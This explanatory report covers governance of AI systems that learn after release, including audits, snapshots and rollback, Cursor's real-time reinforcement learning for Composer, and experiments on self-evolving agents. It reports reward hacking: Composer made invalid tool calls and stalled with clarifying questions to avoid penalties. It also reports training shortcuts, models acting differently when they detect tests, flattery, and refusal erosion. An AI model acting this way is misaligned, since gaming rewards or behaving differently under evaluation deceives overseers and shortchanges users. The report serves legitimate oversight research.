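# Periodic behavioural audits, state snapshots and rollback for AI systems that learn after release

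## AI systems that learn after release and the three tools proposed for them

Learning after release is any lasting change in an AI system's behaviour that comes from what it encounters in use, such as corrections from users, documents it reads and the results of its own actions. The deepest form is a change to the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. Most developers prevent this by adjusting the weights during training and then fixing them at release. A model whose weights do not change between released versions is called a frozen model, and a test of it stays informative until the next version comes out. A system that keeps learning can move away from the behaviour its testers examined, which engineers call drift.

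Three tools for governing such systems recur in the literature, though most people who propose them have in mind systems that are not yet sold. A behavioural audit runs a system through a set of tests and compares the results with a standard or with the system's own earlier results. A snapshot is a saved copy of everything that shapes the system's behaviour, meaning its weights, memory, instructions, tools and settings; a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights alone. An operator can use either to perform a rollback, which replaces the running system's state with the saved one. An update record is a log of what the system learned from, when, and what change of state followed. Roughly, an audit can detect that behaviour has changed, an update record can help explain why, and a rollback can undo the change.

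### From a frozen model to one that learns in use

Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a blog post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this sequence and mainly argues that the freezing step is easy to overlook but matters most. Developers do replace frozen models by collecting feedback, training a new version on it, evaluating that version and releasing it. But training and use stay separate, so a government institute that tests a model before release is testing the same model that people will use.

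The post's running example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Normally, developers train CodeBot on code repositories up to a cutoff date, then freeze and evaluate it, and users work with that same version for months until version 2 arrives. In the alternative, CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept a suggestion, reject one or type a correction. By month six, its weights differ from those it had in month one and from those the evaluators tested. Continued learning is attractive because a frozen CodeBot trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, cannot pick up a team's coding conventions, and will repeat a mistake that its users have corrected many times.

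Suppose evaluators put three questions to CodeBot before release. Can it write malware? It refuses and explains why. Can it help to exploit known vulnerabilities? Only to a limited extent, and with warnings. Does it write secure code by default? Yes. The post then describes three ways in which six months of ordinary use could make such answers obsolete:

- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploitation because that knowledge was in the stream it learned from.
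- Users push back on refusals, often truthfully ("I'm a security professional"). If updates favour whatever leaves users satisfied, CodeBot comes to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it.
- CodeBot picks up the difference between test-like questions and ordinary ones, and behaves more cautiously when the questions look like a test.

The second case is similar to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The third is the hardest for an auditor, because repeating the original tests would reveal no problem. All three are thought experiments, and the post contains no measurement of how fast or how far a real system would drift.

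Testing a system more often may make it better at passing tests without making it any safer, because a system that learns from everything it encounters will also learn from the tests. Snapshots could partly solve this problem, though the post does not discuss this use of them. An auditor could restore a copy of the current state, test the copy with learning switched off, and then delete it, so that the deployed system never learns from the tests. This would not help if the system had already learned elsewhere to recognise a test.

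### Two places where learning can be stored

CodeBot stores what it learns in its weights. Many products already on sale use agent memory instead, which is text or other data that a system keeps outside its weights and consults in later tasks. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude, Anthropic's assistant, appears to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Its weights stay the same.

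One line of notation makes the relation between the two clear. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, a position paper by a computer scientist at Fudan University, writes a model as a probability distribution over decisions,

P_θ(d | c),

where θ stands for the weights, c for the context (everything the model has in front of it when it responds, including any memories that the software has retrieved) and d for the decision or output. Change θ and the behaviour can change. Hold θ fixed and change what reaches c, and the behaviour can change just as well.

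The data company Snowflake demonstrates the second route in *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*. A user asks a retail sales agent how many orders the business had in 2025. The agent answers 11,450 instead of 10,891 because it has counted test orders. The user clicks thumbs-down and comments that the count looks too high. A language model reads the complaint and the log of how the agent reached its answer, then drafts a case file with an open question about test orders. A member of staff who knows the data then approves a rule to leave out rows marked as internal. When a different user later asks about January to June 2026, the agent retrieves the rule and correctly answers 5,451; without the memory it answers 5,734. This is a vendor's test of its own product on synthetic data, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works in general, but it clearly illustrates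 how one user's complaint can lastingly change the answer another user receives without changing the model's weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative limits the term "continual learning" to updates to the weights themselves, made without retraining from scratch, which excludes retrieving documents. It draws this distinction because an operator can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but no reliable method exists for removing a harmful pattern from the weights while leaving the rest intact.

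The distinction is sound, but it defines the governance problem too narrowly. Qiu points out that stored context can change how often a system refuses, how readily it defers and whether it keeps to norms, all after the model has passed its safety evaluation and with θ unchanged. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page can enter the context, end up in a summary and carry over into later sessions. Deleting a memory is also harder once an agent has written new ones based on it, because removing the original leaves the later ones in place. *Context Scaling* therefore calls for governance of changes to both θ and stored context.

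Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, take a similarly broad view from a different starting point. They classify 48 ways of altering a trained model along six dimensions, including what changes (such as weights, prompts or retrieved context) and how long the change lasts. A carefully maintained memory store can last longer than many weight updates. They also note that ordinary retraining gradually turns into continual learning as updates become smaller and more frequent and the developer constrains them to protect older knowledge. There is no sharp line between a system whose developer releases a new version every few hours and one that learns continuously.

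"Continual learning" below keeps the narrow Oxford meaning, updates to the weights. "Learning after release" covers both places.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the loss of safety training

Although learning in the weights is useful, developers freeze them. The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses proficiency on old tasks as it learns new ones (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*).

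The cause lies in how training works. In its simplest form, one training step changes the weights by the rule

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where L measures the model's error on the current batch of examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The rule moves the weights downhill on the current error. Earlier tasks appear nowhere in it. A neural network spreads what it knows across weights that serve many purposes at once, so a step that helps with today's examples can damage what the model learned last year, and the rule supplies no signal that this has happened. According to Transformer, researchers first saw the effect in toy networks more than 35 years ago, it persists in large language models, and some evidence suggests that larger models may suffer from it more. Brains seem to manage by dividing the work: the hippocampus stores new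 memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex adjusts slowly.

Developers have partial remedies. They can mix old training examples in with the new ones, so that L covers both. They can also use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. This also helps with governance, because the operator can restore the original model exactly by removing the added weights. Transformer compares the technique to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for modifying recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. For large changes, developers retrain on the old and new material together, which is slow and expensive.

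Safety training has no special protection from any of this. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by the same means as they teach it everything else, for instance by adjusting its weights towards responses that human raters prefer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) identify two ways a safe model that learns continually could become unsafe. A malicious user could feed it corrupted data, or the model could lose its safety training by accident while learning something harmless. For now, frozen weights prevent both. Transformer remarks that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably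 make it forget its original training eventually.

Because knowledge is spread across shared weights, nobody can reliably remove one bad lesson. The dependable remedy is a rollback, which restores a whole earlier state and erases everything the system has learned since, including what was useful.

### What the proposals contain

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible responses. Drift bounds would require a released model to stay within some measurable distance of the state that evaluators examined, with automatic re-evaluation if it strays too far. Update logging would require developers to record in detail what the model learned in use, so that investigators could later work out how its behaviour changed. Compartmentalisation would separate stable components, which carry the safety behaviour, from those that learn. Continuous certification would replace a single approval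 with ongoing monitoring that gives regulators a real-time view of the model's behaviour.

Two of these correspond closely to audits and update records. Rollback is not on the list, although a drift bound seems to require something like a snapshot, because nobody can measure how far a model has drifted without having kept the original model, or at least a full set of its test results.

Choosing what to measure is the harder part of setting a drift bound. Distance between weights is easy to compute but a poor guide to behaviour. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from MIT in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. That edit was deliberate, and learning from users would rarely be so well targeted, but a bound on the number of altered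 weights would not have caught it. Distance between behaviours is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it depends entirely on which behaviours the tests cover.

The post presents interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a promising approach. If researchers knew which 50 internal features implement refusal, a developer could check those features after every batch of updates and might catch the decay before it showed in behaviour. However, existing methods describe a model that is not changing, and the post acknowledges that tools for tracking these features as a model learns do not exist yet.

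In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor, forecasts regulatory pressure more than he recommends policy. Some laws, including parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, select the models they cover by the computing power used in training. Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability if a model can gain abilities afterwards. And if each customer's use changes that customer's own copy, there will be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend expects calls for continuous monitoring and for examining individual instances, which are copies of a system that each have their own learned state. Regulators might also restrict how developers allow their models to change in the first place.

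He acknowledges that monitoring an instance continuously means watching what one person or firm does with it, which raises privacy concerns. Feasibility would depend on where the instances run, because an auditor can reach a thousand copies on a developer's servers far more easily than a thousand on people's own computers. Much of the essay is about who should be liable for what a user teaches a system, a question that EU law has begun to address.

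Qiu gives the fullest list, and it is the only one of these proposals to include all three tools. In Qiu's proposal, operators should record consent and the permissions attached to each source, preserve the provenance of whatever the system writes into memory, keep versions of both memories and model checkpoints, evaluate behaviour after updates, and support rollback and forgetting. When something goes wrong, the incident record should trace the harmful decision to the retrieved passage, tool output, memory entry, policy change or model update that preceded it. Users should be told about material changes in behaviour.

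Qiu also wants rollbacks of stored memory and of model weights to remain separately auditable, a point the paper covers in one sentence. An operator who restores last month's weights but leaves the memory store alone may find that the unwanted behaviour persists, because the entries that prompted it still enter the context. Restoring only the memory does not undo what has already been learned in the weights. Without separate records, an investigator could not tell which date the memory and the weights had each been restored to.

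Goemans and colleagues add only that monitoring after release could be a strategy, and that much depends on the form continual learning takes.

All of these proposals are sketches. A legislator could take headings from them but would have to write nearly all the detail. None gives a figure for permissible drift, a test suite, the fields of a log or a retention period for snapshots. There is more work in other contexts on how often to audit and what should trigger an extra audit. *Context Scaling* is a position paper without an experiment, and the Oxford post states that none of its four responses is fully developed.

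### Whether continual learning will arrive

There is a reasonable case for not developing these tools now. Wilf-Townsend himself writes that "Continual learning may never happen", or that it may be benign, little more than a better memory for users' needs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is alarmed by continual learning, but judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off.

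Continual learning may be unnecessary. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer, explains the argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, though he disagrees with it. Employers often say that a new hire needs six months to become useful. If a record of those six months fitted into the context window, the stretch of text that a model can work with at one time, the model could learn the job by reading it, without any change to its weights. Context windows have grown a great deal, and Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 25 novels. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, thinks that continual learning fascinates researchers more than its importance justifies, and that further scaling alone will produce something indistinguishable from human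 learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models would transform the world even without continual learning.

Patel replies that much of what matters in a job cannot be practised in advance. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model against the same programming exercise, but not against the same election campaign or court case, so the model has to learn from scarce experience in the world. He also argues that a context which grows with every user and every month does not scale, whereas storing lessons in weights compresses them, which helps a learner to generalise. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes into serving users, and says the laboratory currently learns almost nothing from it.

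Industry insiders disagree about how soon the problem will be solved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that it is a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With about a month of the year left, no such solution is publicly known, though research has progressed.

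This dispute about the weights only partly affects the case for the three tools. If the sceptics are right and six months of experience end up in a very long context or a memory store, the system's behaviour in month six will still differ from what evaluators saw, and it will differ from one instance to the next. Repeated audits and update records will therefore still be needed. However, the hardest part of the problem, that nobody can delete a lesson once the system has learned it, will no longer apply. Rollback will also be easier, because copying a memory store is easier than storing another full set of weights for every customer.

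### What is on sale in late 2026

Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Nothing published since then overturns this. In June 2026 Goemans and colleagues still described the current generation of language models as largely static. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), from the same month, states that existing models cannot learn continually or move what they pick up in context into their long-term weights.

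Their paper proposes a remedy, which Google publicised in a blog post on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's article *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a cycle with two phases. While "awake", the model serves users and holds new information in fast, short-term components. While "asleep", it takes no input. It first transfers the short-term material into previously dormant weights, so that new facts do not overwrite old ones, and then trains on filtered examples that it has generated itself. In one test, the model learned to translate into a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss on the earlier ones, whereas models trained with standard methods forgot them. The article discusses what will follow "if this design ships", which implies that it has not shipped.

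The design might suit auditors better than CodeBot does, if it ships. Long-term weights would change only during sleep, so a developer could take a snapshot before each sleep cycle and run an audit after it, before the model returned to use. The short-term components would still change between cycles. The journal's author worries that the updates would run on a schedule nobody outside Google could see.

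Neither of two other reports from 2026 shows a product that updates its weights from use, though both could be read that way. In July Elon Musk promised that users of Grok 4.5 would notice a meaningful improvement every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*. He was speaking of the model together with Grok Build, the coding software around it, and weekly gains could come from changes to that software or from ordinary new versions released in quick succession. He did not claim that the weights update from use. In November a team led from the University of Illinois reported that an open model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights. The best result, according to the Rio Times, was a rise from 57.2% to 63.8% on mathematics problems that the model had not seen. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and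 three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. This was research on practice problems, and nobody has replicated it. The researchers want a person to approve each self-made model.

As of late November 2026, no general-purpose model on sale is publicly known to update its own weights from use. The public evidence is limited, because developers disclose little about how often they alter their models, and outsiders cannot easily tell a frozen model from one that changes without announcement.

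Some specialised models are already retrained after release. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has raised $45 million for a platform that retrains customers' models automatically. A customer chooses an openly available model and connects the platform to its own applications, and the platform retrains the model on feedback from those applications. The companies Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory's founders insist that people keep control of the training, which they say distinguishes their product from unsupervised self-improvement. In 2025, the coding company Cursor was already updating its Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, several times a day. It also retrains Composer, a larger coding model, on its users' responses.

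## Cursor's Composer, a coding model retrained on its users' responses

Cursor has described in unusual detail how it retrains its coding model, Composer, after release. Programmers type requests in Cursor's code editor, and Composer responds by reading files, running commands and editing the code. Cursor trains Composer with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Like other developers, Cursor first does this on simulated tasks. It then continues training on live users' responses, a method it calls "real-time RL". Composer therefore keeps learning after release, in batches, and each update changes it for everybody because all users share one set of weights.

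### The earlier Tab model

Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-suggestion model. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how users' reactions to its suggestions become training data. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

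0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training on this reward therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The weights move according to a formula called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

In this formula, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action in that state, R is the reward and J is the average reward. Actions with a positive reward become more likely, those with a negative reward become less likely, and those with zero reward contribute nothing. E is the average over actions taken by the current model. Once the weights change, the old data come from a different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect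 data again. For Tab, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Five hours from one version to the next

Composer does longer and more varied work than Tab, but the loop is similar. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, describe these steps:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction.
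3. A data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, an in-house test of coding ability.
6. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle begins again.

The process takes about five hours. This speed keeps the training data fresh, which matters for the same reason as with Tab. The signal is still noisy, though, and each update needs a lot of data. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the infrastructure, gives one reason in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the developer can compare the attempts, but with a real user it gets only one attempt.

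Cursor accepts the noise because users are much harder to simulate than computers. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in the same interview that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it. This is an anecdote without measurements, but it resembles the hypothetical CodeBot's caution around test-like questions.

Cursor keeps most details of the reward secret. Cassano says only that it draws on signs that a user was "happy or sad" with a response. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The other is a language model's assessment of whether the user's next message shows satisfaction. Moving on to another feature counts as satisfaction,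 while pasting in an error report counts against the agent. Composer's reward may use similar measures, but Cursor has not confirmed this.

Cursor reports gains for Composer 1.5, introduced on 9 February 2026, from an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Persistence of the agent's edits in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no baselines or sample sizes. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are decent evidence that the training improves what it targets but weaker evidence that the code got better.

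### Two reward hacks

Composer works through tool calls, which are structured commands to do things such as read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but the policy gradient can explain them without any intention. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1 (invented figures). On a task with a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Broken calls were discarded, so training never made them less likely, and they could become more common on the hardest tasks as genuine attempts declined. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say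 how the company noticed it. Heule and Katz describe Cursor's alerts for unusual rates of tool errors but do not connect them with this case.

The other hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because users do want an assistant to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question carried no such risk, so Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. Because of a quirk in the reward function, this incentive never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Jackson and colleagues write that without intervention, editing rates fall precipitously. In this case they do explain that monitoring caught the problem, and they changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

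In both hacks, the model could do nothing without being penalized. Tab has the same option by design, because withholding a suggestion barely inconveniences a programmer. But Composer's users have asked for work, so its reward has to penalize the model for avoiding it.

Each time, Cursor corrected the reward and kept training. The post does not mention a rollback. Continuing to train is understandable when another version can be ready in five hours, but it leaves users with the faulty version until the new training takes effect.

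### About 1,750 versions a year

A release every five hours would make 1,752 versions a year. An annual audit would examine one of them, and quarterly audits would examine four. If an audit took two weeks, Cursor could release 67 more versions before the auditor finished. The figures of 1,752 and 67 are upper limits, because Cursor does not publish how many versions it releases or how many candidates fail its tests.

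The ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because neighbouring versions are likely to behave similarly and an audit of one also gives evidence about others released the same week. But a fault like the clarifying questions could appear and disappear undetected between two annual audits. The number of versions would also multiply if Cursor gave each customer its own model. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, and a hundred such models, each updated at full pace, would produce 175,200 versions a year.

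An auditor could examine the past year's versions of Composer if Cursor kept them, and storing them appears affordable. During the simulated training of Composer 2, a model with about a trillion weights, Cursor sent each update to its servers as a list of differences from the previous version. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each list took up a few gigabytes, compared with roughly one terabyte for the full model. At five gigabytes per version, a year of updates would need about 9 terabytes, while full copies would need about 1,750 terabytes. Live updates may be larger, since Cassano describes them as very large steps. Dzhulgakov says the method reconstructs the weights exactly, so an auditor with the saved updates could restore and test any version chosen at random. It is not publicly known whether Cursor keeps the updates.

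### What automatic tests can replace

Only automatic tests can keep up with this pace. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, takes its tasks from real sessions of the company's engineers. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Other test suites cover code quality, how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, whether it follows instructions, and whether it refrains from making changes when a user only wants an answer. During training, Cursor runs evaluations on a fixed copy of the software that its customers use.

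Tests like these can take over the routine part of an audit, checking whether each version can still do what the last one did. No outside body could do that every five hours. The tests are much less useful for questions that the developer has not thought of or has not chosen to ask. The suites listed in the technical report do not test whether Composer will write malware or help to exploit a vulnerability, two of the questions that the imaginary evaluators put to CodeBot. Cursor may test for this elsewhere, but its account of the five-hour cycle does not include such a test as a condition of release.

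Cursor found the clarifying questions through monitoring, which suggests that the affected versions had already passed whatever tests it ran before release. The test suite for restraint might even have favoured those versions, because it checks whether a model holds back from editing when it should. Jain (2026) acknowledges in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that experiments on live traffic catch regressions that offline tests miss, including output that looks correct to an automatic grader but feels worse to a developer. These experiments catch a regression only after some users have received the worse version.

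The check can also miss a slow decline. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a guard against a new version that is worse than the previous one. Suppose the test can reliably detect only drops of at least one percentage point, and each version is a tenth of a point worse than the last. Every version passes, yet after 50 versions, or about ten days, performance has fallen by five points. Also comparing each version with a fixed older snapshot would expose the decline. But the tests change too. Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, and Jain warns that scores from version 3.1, introduced in May 2026, are not comparable with earlier ones. To measure drift over a year, someone would have to keep the old model and run it on the new tests.

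Cursor also decides what counts as a "significant" regression, and it can make mistakes with its own tests. In March 2026, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* claimed that no CursorBench test material had leaked into training. In July, a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor's announcement of a model trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, disclosed that an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor was right to leave out the score and remove the data for future models, but outsiders would have struggled to discover the leak. Even Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's leaderboard.

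An outside auditor could therefore do more by examining the release test than by repeating it. The auditor would want to know which behaviours the test covers, how large a decline it tolerates and how often it has stopped a release. Private tests on randomly chosen versions would add a check that the developer did not design, though testing at this frequency would raise false alarms.

### Whether users expose cheating

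Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

Evidence from Composer's successor, Composer 2.5, supports the point about simulation. In one kind of practice task, Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and trained the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. The tasks involved no customers who could complain, and Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring.

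The argument about real users is weaker. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed people, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance could not affect the training. Cursor credits its monitoring with catching the problem with clarifying questions and does not mention complaints. Users' displeasure can correct the training only if it affects the reward. Jackson and colleagues accept a version of this when they write that a higher reward means a better model *if* the reward truly captures what users want.

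Faults are even harder to catch when users like them, as many did at first with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In programming, users may not see the fault at all. Suppose Composer writes code that works today but contains a security hole. The user keeps the code and moves on to the next feature, which counts as success on both of the measures that Heule and Katz describe. Composer typically receives its feedback within an hour, but the hole may go unnoticed for a year. If Cursor rewards these signals, training will reinforce the insecure coding and an A/B test will record an improvement.

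Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users judging the complete outcome instead of a single edit. This should make the feedback more informative, but it will not reveal defects that users cannot see. An independent audit would add most by finding those defects.

### Changes since March 2026

A few weeks after Composer 2's launch, Cassano confirmed that the loop was running and producing a new version every few hours. Cursor was trying to shorten the interval between versions, but he expected it to lengthen later as tasks grew longer. The announcement of Composer 2.5 in May describes its training at some length but doesn't mention real-time RL.

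SpaceX has since bought Cursor, completing the purchase on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). The product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) adds that the product and model teams now work together in SpaceX's AI division. In July, Cursor had promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size. It is not publicly known whether any of these models still learns from users every few hours.

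It is also unclear how many other companies do the same. The start-up Trajectory sells a similar service. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* demonstrates a loop like Tab's with an open-source coding extension. Pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance, while ten seconds without pressing it, or an edit elsewhere, counts as rejection. This is not a commercial service, but it suggests that a company with an editor and a steady supply of users could build a basic version without Cursor's resources. Larger developers have not said whether they have built one, and their silence is only weak evidence that they haven't.

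## Experiments on agents whose behaviour changes as they learn

Most of what is publicly known about Composer comes from Cursor. Outside researchers cannot rerun its training loop, but they can build smaller agents that learn, test them before and after, and publish the results. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for a wide range of agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. They call it "misevolution" when an agent changes itself in unintended ways that cause harm. In nearly all their experiments, nobody attacks the agent or deliberately trains it on harmful examples.

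### The four parts of an agent that can change

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey drawing on 683 papers, write the agent's state at step t as

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t).

Θ stands for the model's weights, M for memory, T for tools and skills (programs and written procedures that the agent can reuse), and W for the workflow, which is the order in which steps run and the way several agents divide a job. Shao and colleagues test the same four parts. After a task, the agent receives feedback, generates possible changes to its state and selects one of them, or none. If δ_t is the selected change and U the operation that applies it, then

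A_{t+1} = U(A_t, δ_t).

Chen and colleagues argue that safety must be checked at each change from A_t to A_{t+1}, and again whenever the agent reuses what it has stored. One check is not enough because content that is harmless in one setting can be harmful in another. Suppose a travel assistant stores a note that it gave an airline the user's passport number. The note is accurate and the disclosure was proper, so a check at the time of storage would find nothing wrong. But if the assistant later treats the note as a precedent and gives the number to a hotel's marketing department, it leaks private data.

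### Retraining the model

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues mainly used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. They ran HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, on four models before and after this training. The share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four. They also tested the two models specialised in coding on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software. These models refused 31.3% and 32.5% of the requests before the training, and 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards.

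The model became less safe even when the practice problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A likely explanation is catastrophic forgetting, since the training rewarded only solving problems. But the model was not safe to begin with, as it already wrote malware for two requests in three. The result is therefore good evidence that self-training can erase weak safety training, but weaker evidence about models with strong safety training.

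SEAgent, a small model that operates a computer, sets itself practice tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 test cases, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites, fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for cases involving reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and stayed at zero for social media. The 140 cases were split among ten categories, so no single category's result is strong evidence.

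Unlike Composer, neither method learns from people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes an experiment closer to Composer's situation, in which four open models trained on conversations rated by simulated users. The models became more dishonest when the raters had biased preferences than when the raters were normal. Under pressure, they more often contradicted what they had stated as true in answer to a neutral question. The effect was larger when the models directly imitated the favoured conversations than when they trained with KTO, a method that learns from preferences. Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the experiment suggests that training on satisfaction can reduce honesty even when nobody supplies malicious data.

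### Adding memories to an unchanged model

Shao and colleagues report the largest fall in refusals in a test that left the model's weights unchanged. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws general strategies from its past work, and ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, for three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems. They then gave the model these strategies along with the 160 malware requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out (the attack success rate) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

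Some of the fall may come from changes in the prompt's length or wording. Before learning, the model's only general instruction was to be a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, a much longer prompt also encouraged it to use the strategies to complete the current task.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the effect of length. They gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful tasks in a web browser or a simulated household. With a fixed set of memories, every model got worse on all three test sets, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. In a second experiment, where memories accumulated during use, GPT-4o's attack success rate on browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with equally long but irrelevant instructions, the rate was 38%. Claude Sonnet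 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 22% with the memories and was 17% with the irrelevant instructions. The content of the memories therefore mattered much more than their length. However, the replacement text did not encourage the model to complete tasks, so the doubt about the wording of SE-Agent's prompt remains.

Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most cases, the memories contained steps for completing a task and nothing about when to stop. In a minority, the agent had become no less cautious, but the memories had helped it format its commands correctly, so it completed a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to do. These made up 38.9% of the changed cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests. An auditor should therefore record why an agent failed to do harm, because an agent that fails through lack of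 skill may succeed after a little practice.

Memories can also help keep agents safe. In another experiment, agents received both harmful and harmless requests while they were learning. Attack success rose much less when the agents' refusals were stored in memory, but GPT-4o then completed fewer ordinary tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

A second experiment by Shao and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that memory can cause unsafe behaviour. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of three successful and three failed interactions, the past success rate of each available action, and a new request. In one medical case where the record favoured reassurance, the agent suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the memories, but with them the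 average unsafe rate was 71.8%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

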